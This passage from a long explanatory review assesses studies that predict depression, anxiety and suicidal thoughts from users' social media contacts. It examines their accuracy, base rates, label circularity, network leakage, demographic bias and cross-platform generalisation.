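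Gender is one possible explanation. Among held-out users with the same predicted anxiety, women's actual anxiety scores were about half a standard deviation higher than men's. When the researchers adjusted for gender, the association between predicted and actual scores fell to 0.11 for anxiety and 0.06 for post-traumatic stress, and neither was statistically significant. The followed accounts may therefore have predicted these two conditions partly by revealing users' gender. The associations for depression (0.17) and anger (0.21) remained stronger.

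The predictions also didn't clearly distinguish one condition from another. People with high depression scores usually had high anxiety scores too, with a correlation of 0.77 in the training data. When the researchers used all four predicted scores together, only the anger prediction added information specific to its own condition. The depression score might have measured general distress rather than depression specifically.

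### Friends, followers and mentions in Brazil

A much larger dataset, SetembroBR, contains 46.8 million tweets in Portuguese from 18,819 users, including 1,684 with depression and 2,219 with an anxiety disorder. Neuroscience News' *A New Model Predicts Depression and Anxiety Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that these users had announced their own diagnosis or treatment. Their data come from before the diagnosis. The dataset matches each of them with seven other users who have the same apparent gender and a similar number of tweets from similar dates. This prevents a program from identifying ill users just by how much they tweet. However, some of the comparison users may have had depression without mentioning it.

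Oliveira and Paraboni (2024), in *A Bag-of-Users approach to mental health prediction from social media data*, compared users' own tweets with the identities of their contacts as predictors of mental health. For the tweets, they trained a version of BERT, a neural network that represents words in context. For the contacts, they used the same kind of grid as in the study of followed accounts, with separate grids for friends, followers and people the user mentioned.

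Oliveira (2023), in *Predição de transtornos de saúde mental em redes sociais*, also tried node2vec on the same data. This method takes random walks through the network, for example from a user to an account they mention, then to someone else who mentions that account. Each user gets a list of 64 numbers, and users who often appear near each other on the walks get similar lists. Two people can therefore get similar lists without sharing a contact, if their contacts are connected through other people. Node2vec could also use many more accounts, about 171,000 for mentions in the depression data, compared with 19,500 in the grid.

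The table shows each method's F1 for the ill group. One person in eight was ill, so a program that flagged everybody would score 0.22.

| Data and method | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging everybody | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Own tweets, counts of word categories | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Own tweets, BERT | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Friends, grid | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Friends, random walks | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Followers, grid | 0.32 | 0.29 |
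| Followers, random walks | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mentions, grid | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mentions, random walks | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Whether contacts reveal more than the target's own words depends on how well the program uses those words. Contacts' identities nearly always predicted better than counts of word categories, but they at best matched BERT for depression and were slightly worse for anxiety. *Mental health prediction from social media connections*, a later paper from the same group, concludes that contacts can outperform text, but it compared them only with word counts and word categories.

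Mentions gave the best result, but they are the least independent of the target. The target mentions someone by typing the person's name into a tweet, so deleting the target's own tweets would also remove this information. Followers are a better test because the target doesn't choose them. The random-walk method using followers' identities detected 69% of the users with depression. Only 23% of the people it flagged had depression, though this is almost twice the base rate of 12.5%.

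None of these programs used anything the contacts had written. A contact's identity can be informative even if the contact never posts, so the results do not show whether contacts' posts reveal depression.

### ContrastEgo: combining contacts' tweets with the target's

Graph neural networks can use contacts' words as well as their identities. MentalSpot (2021) and MentalNet (2022) both took people's social circles into account when detecting depression. MentalNet built a network from each user's replies, mentions and quote-tweets, in which one user reposts another's tweet with a comment. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Graph Representation Learning for Depression Screening with Transformer*, developed a system called ContrastEgo, which also tracks how this network changes over time. It works as follows:

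1. A language model trained on tweets turns each tweet into a text embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. For each period, usually a year, the program averages the embeddings of each person's tweets.
2. The program builds a snapshot of the target's network in that period. Each link records how many times the target and a friend interacted through replies, mentions and quote-tweets. In this system, a "friend" is anyone with whom the target interacted, and the program drops everyone else.
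3. Graph convolutions combine the target's numbers with the friends', using separate learned weights for the three types of interaction. This produces one summary of the target and another of the whole circle.
4. A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, processes the snapshots in order. Its attention weights determine how much each period counts, and the program averages the results.
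5. A final layer estimates the probability that the target has depression.

The "Contrast" in the name refers to contrastive training. During training, the program is penalised if people with the same label have dissimilar summaries, or if people with different labels have similar ones. Suppose it compares a depressed target with one other depressed person and one well person. The similarity scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and a fixed setting, the temperature, is 0.5. The penalty is

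−ln( e^(0.8/0.5) / (e^(0.8/0.5) + e^(0.2/0.5)) ) = −ln(4.95 / 6.44) = 0.26

If the two similarity scores were swapped, so that the target resembled the well person more, the penalty would be 1.46. The program adjusts its weights to reduce both these penalties and its prediction errors. It also compares people with summaries of social circles, which makes a depressed person's summary more like the summaries of other depressed people's circles.

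Kuo and colleagues tested the system on 242 Twitter users with a diagnosis of depression and 349 others, using five-fold cross-validation. With five tweets per person and four friends per year, its AUC was 0.87. Removing the network lowered the AUC most, to 0.80, while removing either the contrastive training or the transformer lowered it to 0.85.

However, the program had only five tweets a year from each target, a tiny sample of what most people post. Contacts' tweets helped less when the program had more of the target's own.

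| Target's own tweets | AUC without contacts | AUC with contacts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per year | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 5 per year | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 5 per six months | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 5 per three months | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The depressed users in the Brazilian data had tweeted about 1,400 times on average. A program that used all of a person's tweets might gain less than 0.04 from contacts, but Kuo and colleagues did not test this.

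With five tweets per three months, several simpler graph neural networks that used contacts' data had an AUC of 0.85, the same as ContrastEgo without that data. MentalNet's AUC was 0.86. Including contacts' data did not guarantee better results, so ContrastEgo's result also depended on how it processed that data.

### Friends' words or the target's activity?

In addition to friends' tweets, the network part of ContrastEgo records how often the target interacted with people, which differed greatly between the two groups.

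| Average per user | Depressed group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 63 | 89 |
| Replies | 1,379 | 3,119 |
| Mentions | 891 | 1,804 |
| Quote-tweets | 35 | 283 |

The comparison group had more than twice as many replies and eight times as many quote-tweets. Depressed people may interact less, but differences in how researchers gathered the two groups could also produce this gap. Kuo and colleagues gave the program the same number of friends for every target in each period, so it couldn't tell the groups apart by counting friends. But the links still carried information about the interactions, and someone with almost no quote-tweets would have a nearly empty quote network. The program could have used that without learning anything from what the friends wrote.

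Kuo and colleagues also varied the number of friends. Raising it from two to eight increased the AUC from 0.85 to 0.88, which they present as evidence that social connections are valuable. But the version that ignored contacts also improved, from 0.80 to 0.82, probably because the researchers discarded any period in which a target had too few friends. Requiring eight friends changed which parts of people's histories the program used, and some of the improvement probably came from that. Three standard graph neural networks did not improve with more friends' data.

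A better test would have replaced each target's friends with random strangers while keeping the links and interaction counts the same. An AUC that stayed at 0.87 would have meant that the friends' words added nothing, while a drop to 0.80 would have meant that they accounted for the whole gain.

### Social influence and questionnaires

ContrastEgo relied on existing diagnoses, which miss people who have never seen a doctor. Yang and Li (2025), in *Psychological and Behavioral Insights From Social Media Users*, instead used questionnaire scores for 1,047 users. They analyzed each person's status updates to estimate emotions and personality traits and to represent the context in which words appeared. They then combined these with the friendship network to calculate "influence features", meant to capture how friends affect one another.

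Using all the influence features, their classifier had an accuracy of 77% and a precision of 80%. A version that combined emotion features with the corresponding influence features had a precision of 81% and an F1 of 79%. These figures are higher than those from Brazil, but a direct comparison would have to account for the share of depressed people in each sample. The influence features combine a user's own posts with data from their network, so we can't tell from the 77% how accurate a classifier using only friends' data would be. The features also may not measure influence, since people who became friends because their moods were similar could produce the same values.

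### How much do contacts add?

Oliveira describes how Shrestha and Spezzano (2019) looked for depressed users on an Australian mental health forum, using the users' text and three measures of who replied to whom. These included how often people replied to each other and how many of a person's contacts were connected to one another. Average precision, which summarises precision across different cut-offs, rose from 0.71 with text alone to 0.78 with the network measures added, but fell to 0.67 when the researchers also added node2vec numbers. People had labelled only 159 of the 1,716 users, and an algorithm had copied labels to the rest from similar users, so part of the result may be circular.

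| Study data | Measure | Target's own data | Contact data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram captions and comments | AUC | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Australian forum | Average precision | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| ContrastEgo, 5 tweets per year | AUC | 0.80 | Not tested | 0.87 |
| ContrastEgo, 5 tweets per three months | AUC | 0.85 | Not tested | 0.89 |
| Brazilian Twitter, depression | F1 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.40 | Not tested |
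| Brazilian Twitter, anxiety | F1 | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.34 | Not tested |

The measures differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. In each study that combined contacts' data with the target's own, the best combination did better than the target's data alone, though the Instagram test was too small to be sure. The gains in the table range from 0.04 to 0.10.

Contacts look most useful when a program has few of the target's words or analyzes them crudely. ContrastEgo gained most from contacts when it had only one tweet a year from the target. In Brazil, contacts' identities predicted better than word categories, but no better than BERT. On Instagram, Ricard and colleagues found that comments predicted better than captions, but their program reduced the captions to ratings from word lists. Their finding might not hold if a modern language model read the captions in full.

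This suggests that contacts' posts would be most useful for people who rarely post, but these studies largely excluded such people. The Instagram study included only people with at least 25 posts, and the study of followed accounts included only people with at least 25 tweets. ContrastEgo discarded periods in which someone had tweeted too little or had too few friends.

There is even less evidence for anxiety. Contacts' identities predicted it slightly less well than depression in both the American and Brazilian samples, and neither ContrastEgo nor the Instagram study tried to predict it. None of these studies ran the most direct test for either condition, which would measure how well a program could identify people who have it using only what their contacts had posted on their own pages.

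## Can contacts' posts give early warning of suicidal thoughts?

Shimgekar and colleagues used Reddit data to test whether contacts' posts alone could give early warning of suicidal thoughts. An earlier study in Japan looked at people's friends and the groups they had joined, but not at anything they wrote.

### Suicide-related groups on mixi

*Suicide Ideation of Individuals in Online Social Networks* (Masuda, Kurahashi and Onari, 2013) used data from mixi, a Japanese social network with more than 27 million registered users, who could create groups on any subject. The researchers found seven busy groups with "suicide" in their names and dropped three whose names suggested a different purpose, such as encouraging members to live. They counted anyone in the other four as having suicidal thoughts. They compared the resulting 9,990 active users with 228,949 users who belonged to none of the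 suicide or depression groups they had found.

| Average per user | Suicide groups | Comparison group | AUC of this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups joined | 284 | 46 | 0.867 |
| Share of pairs of friends who know each other | 8.7% | 15.0% | 0.690 |
| Share of friends in a suicide group | 1.10% | 0.12% | 0.643 |
| Number of friends | 83 | 66 | 0.549 |

Adding age, gender and time since registration to these four measures gave an AUC of 0.873, hardly better than the number of groups alone.

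The share of friends who belonged to a suicide group was nine times as high for members as for non-members, but it was still only about one in 90. Many members probably had no such friend, which limits how much this measure can reveal. With the other measures held constant, each extra percentage point in this share multiplied the odds of belonging to a suicide group by 1.33. For someone with 83 friends, having one friend in a suicide group would therefore raise the odds by about 41%.

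The number of groups a person has joined was the strongest predictor, but it may have little to do with suicide. Someone who has joined 284 groups is more likely than someone who has joined 46 to belong to almost any particular group. Masuda and colleagues repeated the analysis for depression groups, where the number of groups joined had an AUC of 0.860, but did not repeat it for groups on a neutral subject. They conjecture that people who join many groups may be lonely offline.

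The finding that members' friends were less likely to know each other agrees with an earlier survey of American adolescents. However, the same was true in mixi's depression groups, and De Choudhury and colleagues had found the opposite among depressed Twitter users, whose circles were unusually close-knit.

Masuda and colleagues acknowledge that people may join a suicide group because a friend or relative has died, not because they have suicidal thoughts themselves. The study also compared existing members with non-members, whereas an early warning would have to use data from before someone joined.

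### Choosing contacts on Reddit

In a study published in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, Shimgekar and colleagues tried to predict a person's first post in r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum about suicidal thoughts. From an archive of Reddit for April 2019, they selected 500 people who had posted in the forum and used only their activity before that first post, which included about ten posts on average. For comparison, they used the first ten posts of 500 people who had never taken part in a mental health forum.

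Their program found each target's contacts and combined their posts with the target's in four steps:

1. It collected everyone who had exchanged comments with the target, then everyone who had exchanged comments with those people, up to three steps away.
2. It built a network in which two people were linked if either had commented on the other's posts. More comments meant a stronger link.
3. It calculated six centrality scores for each person, which measure how prominent someone is in a network. It added the six together and kept the ten people with the highest totals.
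4. For each of the target's posts, it took the ten posts by these contacts that were closest in time. A language model then learned to distinguish the two groups from the combined text.

The table shows how the scoring works, with invented scores for two people in a network of about 1,000.

| Centrality score | What it measures | Popular commenter | Close friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-degree | How many people comment on their posts | 0.20 | 0.01 |
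| Out-degree | How many people's posts they comment on | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Closeness | How few steps separate them from everyone else | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Eigenvector | How well connected their own contacts are | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Betweenness | How often they are on the shortest path between two others | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| PageRank | How often a random walk through the network visits them | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 1.32 | 0.43 |

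The program would choose the popular commenter even if the target talked to the close friend every day and had never spoken to the commenter. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the total approximates prominence rather than influence. Using only the two degree scores, only the eigenvector score or only PageRank lowered F1 from 0.90 to 0.88, so the exact formula mattered little.

### What contacts' posts added

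The revised version tested the program with five-fold cross-validation.

| Text used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Target's own posts | 0.84 |
| Contacts' posts alone | 0.82 |
| Target's and contacts' posts | 0.90 |
| Both, plus every comment | 0.64 |

The program did almost as well with contacts' posts alone as with the target's own. Its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.74, so in groups of equal size it would flag 74 of every 100 people who later posted in r/SuicideWatch and about six of every 100 who didn't. It still needed the target's comments to find the contacts, and the dates of the target's posts to choose which of the contacts' posts to use.

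Comments made the predictions worse. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that replies often contain sympathy or advice, which can hide the target's state of mind. Another possible reason is that the language model in the Reddit study could process only about 400 words at a time, so comments may have crowded out more useful text. On Instagram, however, Ricard and colleagues had found that comments seemed to reveal more about depression than people's own captions did.

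In the first version, which tested the program on a single split of the users, adding contacts' posts raised F1 from 0.85 to 0.96. The revised version used cross-validation, which reduced the gain from 0.11 to 0.06.

Even the smaller gain depended on the settings. Shimgekar and colleagues tried one to five contacts, from networks reaching one to five steps from the target. Only one of the 25 combinations, five contacts and three steps, was more accurate than the target's own posts alone (90% against 84%). With four contacts and three steps, accuracy was 82%. It is hard to see why a fifth contact would help so much, and some of the advantage may come from choosing the setting that happened to suit these 1,000 people.

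### How early is the warning?

On average, people in the first group posted in r/SuicideWatch 1.5 days after their last post elsewhere. A program that waited for that last post would leave little time to help. Shimgekar and colleagues could have tested for an earlier warning by hiding everything from the final week or two, but they report no such test.

The program may also have used information that would not have been available in time. The posts "closest in time" to a target's post could include some that contacts wrote afterwards. If the network included replies to the r/SuicideWatch post, people who answered it could have counted as the target's contacts, and their posts would be an obvious clue. The first version's description of the method gives no cut-off date for contacts' posts or for replies.

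Posting in the forum is also an imperfect sign of suicidal thoughts. Some people post there because they are worried about someone else, and many people with suicidal thoughts never post about them. Shimgekar and colleagues cite an estimate that only 46% of people who have such thoughts disclose them. As a check, they used a separate language model and found that people's first posts in r/SuicideWatch expressed more suicidal thinking than their earlier posts elsewhere. The researchers note that joining the forum may itself explain part of the difference. Because the archive covered a single month, some of these "first" posts may have come from people who had posted there before.

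### Did the choice of users create the difference?

Everyone in the first group posted in a mental health forum, and nobody in the comparison group ever did. This could make the two groups' contacts different even if contacts reveal nothing about suicidal thoughts.

Suppose people who use mental health forums often talk to each other, so that 30% of their contacts also use these forums, compared with 5% of other people's contacts. A program looks at ten contacts per person and flags anyone with at least two who use the forums. If the contacts are independent, it will flag 85% of the first group and 9% of the comparison group, for an F1 of 0.88. But it only detects people who use mental health forums, and would flag forum users without suicidal thoughts just as often as those with them.

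The contacts' posts are consistent with this. Phrases such as "mental health", "suicide prevention" and "emotional support" were common in the posts of the first group's contacts, as they would be in a support forum. Sad words were about equally frequent in the two groups' own posts, but nearly twice as frequent in the first group's text when the researchers added the contacts' posts.

Shimgekar and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the signal is real:

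- **The program ignored topics when it chose contacts.** It used only the pattern of comments. But Reddit users meet in forums devoted to particular subjects, so people who comment in a support forum will have contacts from that forum.
- **Other people's posts did not help.** Adding posts by random strangers lowered F1 to 0.68, and adding posts by the lowest-ranked contacts lowered it to 0.73. The program therefore needed the right contacts, not just more text. However, random strangers would be no more likely to use mental health forums in one group than in the other, so this result fits both explanations.
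- **Clinicians reviewed 150 histories.** Such a review can check whether the labels are reasonable. It can't show whether the two groups' contacts would have differed anyway.
- **Contacts outside r/SuicideWatch still helped.** In the first version, removing every contact who had posted there lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.90, still above the 0.85 for the target's own posts.

The last test is the most convincing, because it rules out the possibility that the program only recognised other people who posted in r/SuicideWatch. But the gain from contacts fell by about half in that test, and the remaining contacts could still have been active in forums for depression or anxiety. A better comparison group would be people who use those forums but never post in r/SuicideWatch.

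### Studies with more similar groups

Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Signs*, came closer to that comparison. All their users came from a Dutch help forum for adolescents. A classifier applied to the whole forum identified 284 users who later wrote about suicidal thoughts or behaviour and 7,256 who did not. The researchers then tested whether a second program could predict which group each user would fall into from up to 30 of the user's earlier posts and replies.

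The program had a balanced accuracy of 0.73. This is the average of the shares of at-risk users and other users it classified correctly, so guessing would give about 0.50. When the researchers added the full text of the posts that users had replied to, balanced accuracy was 0.72. Other people's writing still had some value, because the titles and tags of those discussions, which the program already had, were informative. The added posts came from anyone the user had answered, rather than from prominent contacts. Still, the large benefit seen on Reddit did not appear when everyone came from the same support forum.

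The warning was often short here too. For most users who went on to write about suicide, the post or reply that most influenced the prediction came within the ten days before they did so. For 23%, it came less than a day before.

*Beyond text* (Nikmehr, Bilbao-Jayo and Almeida, 2026) also made its two groups more alike, by drawing both from Reddit posts that contained phrases associated with suicide. People then read the posts to separate those that expressed suicidal thoughts from those that did not. A classifier based on users' positions in comment networks distinguished 118 suicidal users from 98 others with an AUC of 0.69 and an accuracy of 64%. Labelling everyone as suicidal would have been right 55% of the time. A graph neural network that also used the users' own text reached 67% accuracy, but with only about 43 users in each test set, that improvement amounts to one or two people.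 The study identified people who had already expressed suicidal thoughts, so it does not measure early warning.

Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, criticise studies that recruit only from mental health forums, because such studies cannot show how often ordinary users later post there. They followed 6,337 people found through forums on subjects such as books and cooking. About 12% eventually posted in one of ten mental health forums, including r/SuicideWatch.

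Their programs used only the target's own data. The researchers scored them with the concordance index, the chance that, of two people, a program gives the higher risk score to the one who posts in a mental health forum sooner. Predictions based on how much and how widely people posted scored 0.80, compared with 0.76 for predictions based on what they wrote. As with the groups on mixi, people who post more have more chances to post in any given forum. Shimgekar and colleagues at least reduced this problem by giving both groups about the same average number of posts.

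Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether a program could predict how soon someone would post. Their best score was 0.70, among 5,023 people who all eventually posted. They cite an earlier attempt by Liu and colleagues to predict when people would move to r/SuicideWatch, which scored 0.51, almost the same as chance. Neither team used contacts' posts to predict timing, so adding them might improve the predictions.

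Another difficulty is hidden causes, which also make it hard to tell whether friends influence each other. *Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning for Suicide Ideation Detection Through Online Conversations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges a person's risk from a post and the comments beneath it. Its system uses language models to generate reactions the person might have to the comments, then uses these to correct for hidden factors, such as a tendency to conform. This correction, an existing method called front-door adjustment, requires a measurement of something through which the comments affect the person. A generated reaction is not such a measurement, because the language model produces it from the same conversation and has no access to how the person really felt.

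### Acting on a prediction

Shimgekar and colleagues do not present their program as a substitute for a clinical assessment. They note that it used only text from one platform and treated all contacts alike, although some may comfort the target and others may cause harm. They call for tests in other languages, on other platforms and in more natural populations.

They also warn that a false alarm could stigmatise someone, a missed case could delay help, and companies could use the predictions for advertising or profiling. They see a basic dilemma in inferring suicidal thoughts that a person has chosen not to disclose. If users knew a program was looking for such signs, they might write less openly or leave, making a support forum less useful to the people who need it.

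The researchers did not seek approval from an ethics board, because the discussions were public and they contacted nobody. Blum and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee and signed an agreement with the Dutch forum. In their view, whether to contact someone because of a prediction depends on whether the prediction is precise enough, whether contact would violate privacy norms, and whether it would be likely to reduce harm. Their study addressed only precision, and about nine in ten of the users their program flagged did not go on to write about suicide.

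## Would the reported accuracy survive outside the studies?

The Reddit program that read only contacts' posts was far more precise than the Dutch one. Much of the difference comes from who was in each study. Fewer than 4% of the Dutch users went on to write about suicide, whereas researchers selected half of the Reddit users for having posted in r/SuicideWatch.

### When few people are ill

The Reddit program had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.74. In a test with 100 ill and 100 well people, it would correctly flag 74 of the ill people and make 74 / 0.92 = 80.4 flags in total, so it would wrongly flag about 6.4 of the well people. That is a false-positive rate of about 6.4%.

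Suppose the program keeps both rates when a platform runs it on 10,000 people, 2% of whom have the condition.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 148 | 52 | 200 |
| Do not have it | 631 | 9,169 | 9,800 |
| Total | 779 | 9,221 | 10,000 |

Only 148 of the 779 flagged people, or 19%, have the condition, because well people outnumber ill people 49 to 1 and the program wrongly flags 6.4% of the well people. By Bayes' rule, the precision would be 56% at a base rate of 10% and about 5% at a base rate of 0.5%. For half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 2%, the program would have to cut its false-positive rate to 1.5%.

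Depression research also often uses test sets in which half the people have the condition. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) used two such Twitter datasets and noted that about one in ten people is actually depressed.

A precision of 19% is still almost ten times the base rate. That may be good enough for deciding who sees a link to a helpline, but it is far too low to justify a visit from the police. The true precision is probably lower, because the comparison group left out healthy people who use mental health forums, and the program would probably flag them more often than other healthy people.

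### Labels that make the task easier

Someone who announces a diagnosis of depression on Twitter is willing to talk about it, and probably mentions therapy, medication and bad days in other posts. A program can still find those posts after the announcement is deleted from the data. Someone who hides their depression may write no such posts. Their contacts' posts may differ too, since only friends who know about the depression have a reason to ask how the person is doing.

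Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, measured how much the choice of label matters. They gave 1,006 Twitter users questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health, analysed the users' Twitter activity from the previous year, and trained classifiers on two definitions of depression in the same sample.

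| Who counts as depressed | Accuracy | Recall | Share of others correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who used depression-related keywords | 83.6% | 76.9% | 88.9% |
| People above the questionnaire's cut-off | 57% | 52% | 63% |

The keyword version looks far better because it is partly circular. The same posts are used both to label people as depressed and to predict that label. Only half of the people who used the keywords scored above the clinical cut-off.

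In their main test, Kelley and colleagues predicted how severe each person's symptoms were. Language explained 2.5% of the variation in depression scores among people the model wasn't trained on, a correlation of 0.16. If both predicted and actual scores followed a bell curve, 55% of the people in the top half of the predictions would also be in the top half of actual scores, compared with 50% by chance. Age and gender alone did slightly better than language. The model also wasn't specific to depression, since it predicted social anxiety just as well and generalised anxiety slightly better.

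The study used people's own posts, shares and likes, so it didn't directly test what contacts' posts reveal. It also relied on counts of word categories, and a neural network did much better than such counts in the Brazilian data. But the study of followed accounts, which also used questionnaires, found a correlation of only 0.24 for depression. Both results are much weaker than those of most studies that relied on announced diagnoses.

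Poor labels can also make a program look worse than it is, because the comparison group may include people with undisclosed depression, as Aguirre and colleagues point out. Timing also makes labels less accurate. *Then and Now* (2022) questions the practice of applying one announced diagnosis to posts from a long period, during which the person may have been well for months.

### Friends on both sides of the split

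Cross-validation is meant to test a program on people who weren't in its training data, which is harder to arrange when the people know each other. Suppose Maya and Tom are flatmates who share 15 of their 20 contacts, and a random split puts Maya in the training set and Tom in the test set. Their own posts stay in separate sets, but Tom's data includes posts by 15 people whose posts were also used in training, under Maya's label. If Maya is depressed, the program can learn a mutual friend's favourite phrase as a sign of depression and then find the same phrase in Tom's data. When friends tend to share a health status, this raises the score without making the program any better at classifying strangers. The Reddit study ran a similar risk, because one prominent account could serve as a contact for several targets.

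According to *Network Report* (2022), a guide to documenting network datasets, leakage is a common mistake when researchers train and test on a single network, mainly because they split the links at random.

How much leakage inflates results depends on what leaks. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced errors into programs that predict people's traits from brain scans. Putting members of the same family in both the training and test data raised the correlation between predicted and actual traits by at most 0.02, or 0.04 in a sample of only twins. Duplicating a fifth of the participants raised it by up to 0.29. The worst error was including the test cases when choosing the most predictive features, as may have happened with the words in the influenza study. In one dataset,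 this raised the correlation for attention problems from a useless 0.01 to an apparently respectable 0.48.

If a program reads only the targets' own posts, two friends are like siblings in this experiment, and the inflation may be small. If it reads their contacts' posts, two friends who share most of their contacts are closer to duplicates, and the inflation may be larger.

*Neighborhood Stability in Double/Debiased Machine Learning with Dependent Data* (2025) describes a strict remedy, which is to remove from the training set everyone who is linked to a test person or shares a contact with one. In a dense network this leaves almost nobody to train on. Suppose 10,000 people are linked at random and a tenth of them form the test set. If each person has three contacts, about 39% of the others remain in the training set, but if each has ten, practically none do.

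A more practical approach is to split the data along the network's natural divisions, so that few links connect the training and test sets. For example, researchers could train on students at some universities and test on students at others. *TwiBot-22* (2022), a dataset for detecting automated Twitter accounts, includes such a test on ten sub-communities. Methods that used the network carried over to new communities better than other methods, but a good score in the training community did not guarantee a good score in new ones. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) reports that standard network-based detectors were significantly less accurate in communities they had not trained on.

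Some overlap is acceptable, as long as the test matches the intended use. A platform that already knows some users' health could legitimately use their links to friends to guess the friends' health. *A (More) Realistic Evaluation Setup for Generalisation of Community Models* (Verhoeven, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) argues for matching tests to use in programs that detect hate speech and misinformation. Most tests assume a frozen network, while real platforms constantly gain new users and topics. In the paper's experiments, a network-based program's strong results on its original network did not predict how well it would do on unfamiliar networks with only a few labelled examples.

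### Who gets misjudged

A neighbour-based classifier makes predictable mistakes about people who have ill contacts for reasons unrelated to their own health, such as psychiatric nurses, campaigners, and parents who join support groups because of a child's depression. In the earlier example with a base rate of 8%, the classifier gives a well nurse with four ill contacts out of ten a 53% chance of being ill, and an ill person whose ten contacts are all well a 3% chance.

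People with few contacts are hard to flag. By the same arithmetic, someone with two contacts, both ill, reaches only 29%, and someone with three, all ill, reaches 48%. A program with a cut-off of one half could therefore never flag a person with fewer than four contacts, even if all of them were ill. That matters for depression, because the depressed users in De Choudhury and colleagues' study had fewer followers than the comparison group. Kelley and colleagues found no link between their model's errors and the number of followers people had or accounts they followed, but their model didn't depend on contacts.

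Researchers have measured errors by gender and race mostly for programs that read a person's own posts. In one of Aguirre and colleagues' datasets, F1 was 0.77 for white women and 0.41 for women of colour. In the other, women of colour had the highest score, 0.91, and men of colour had the lowest, 0.45. The results probably differ because the datasets contained so few people of colour. The race and gender labels were also another program's guesses, based on people's tweets. But errors were still more common for people of colour when the researchers trained on equal numbers from each group.

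*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024) avoided both problems. Rai, Stade and colleagues recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half white, matched them on age and gender, and asked them about their race and symptoms. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reported depression.

| Posts used for training | White users | Black users |
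|---|---|---|
| White users' | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training a model on Black users' posts did not improve its predictions of depression for Black users, so collecting more diverse data may not be enough. One reason is that white users with more severe depression wrote "I" and "me" more often, but Black users with more severe depression did not.

*Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) tested a language model on data from outside social media and found similar recall for women (0.76) and men (0.74), but the model did worse for Hispanic people than for other groups.

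*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) used posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions, and found that standard programs miss more of the emotion in men's posts than in women's. A program that reads friends' posts might therefore underestimate distress around anyone whose friends are mostly men, whatever that person's own gender.

### A new platform, a later year

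In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) found that depression classifiers performed substantially worse when moved between platforms. Newer language models have not obviously solved the problem. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four such models on a collection of posts labelled as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The AUC was about 0.98 on held-out posts from that collection, but fell to between 0.64 and 0.70 on Reddit and to about 0.60 on Twitter.

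Some of that fall comes from the labels rather than the platform. The Reddit and Twitter posts were labelled for emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted into conditions, so that a sad post counted as depression and an angry one as stress. They argue that the conversion didn't cause the fall, because it was about as large when they merged the three conditions into one. But the merged labels still came from emotions, so a sad tweet about a football result would still count as a sign of illness. Retraining on just 625 Reddit posts or 286 tweets raised the AUC by 0.22 on average, but the models may have been learning the new platform, the new meaning of the labels, or both.

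In *Identifying Depressive Content in Decentralized Social Networks*, Chaves, Lemos and colleagues trained a program to recognise depressive posts on Bluesky, a newer site similar to Twitter. Its F1 was higher on a Twitter dataset (0.91) than on Bluesky (0.81), but the reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of the tweets were depressive, compared with about 14% of the Bluesky posts. They also imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 3% on Bluesky to about 16% on Twitter. If only 14% of the tweets had been depressive, F1 would have been about 0.66. The program also only had to judge single posts, which the researchers had found by searching for words such as "hopeless", rather than identify depressed people.

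In *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, Rutter (2026) recruited Bluesky and Reddit users aged 50 and over and asked whether they had ever had a diagnosis of depression. On Bluesky, those with a diagnosis wrote slightly more negatively, with a correlation of 0.16. On Reddit, no link between depression and the tone of posts remained after correction for the number of tests. Earlier work by the same group had found that phrases typical of distorted thinking, such as all-or-nothing claims, were more common among depressed Twitter users of all ages, but the new study did not find this pattern on either site.

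The group had moved to Bluesky because X restricted access to its data. Such restrictions hinder neighbour-based research more, because it needs the contacts' posts and the links as well as the target's posts. Old datasets also lose items over time. When Verhoeven and colleagues downloaded a set of news articles again, a substantial share was missing, most of it fake news, which the program was supposed to detect.

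These platform studies all tested text classifiers. A program that relies on contacts' identities can transfer even less of its training to another platform, because anything it learned about a particular Twitter account is useless on a site where that account doesn't exist.

### A test that would settle the question

Ahmed and colleagues list three common weaknesses in this field: no proper control group, indirect labels, and analysis after the fact instead of prediction in advance. A study could avoid all three as follows:

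1. Recruit people at random from a platform's ordinary users, including those who rarely post.
2. Fix the program, its cut-off and the planned analysis in advance, after training it in other communities.
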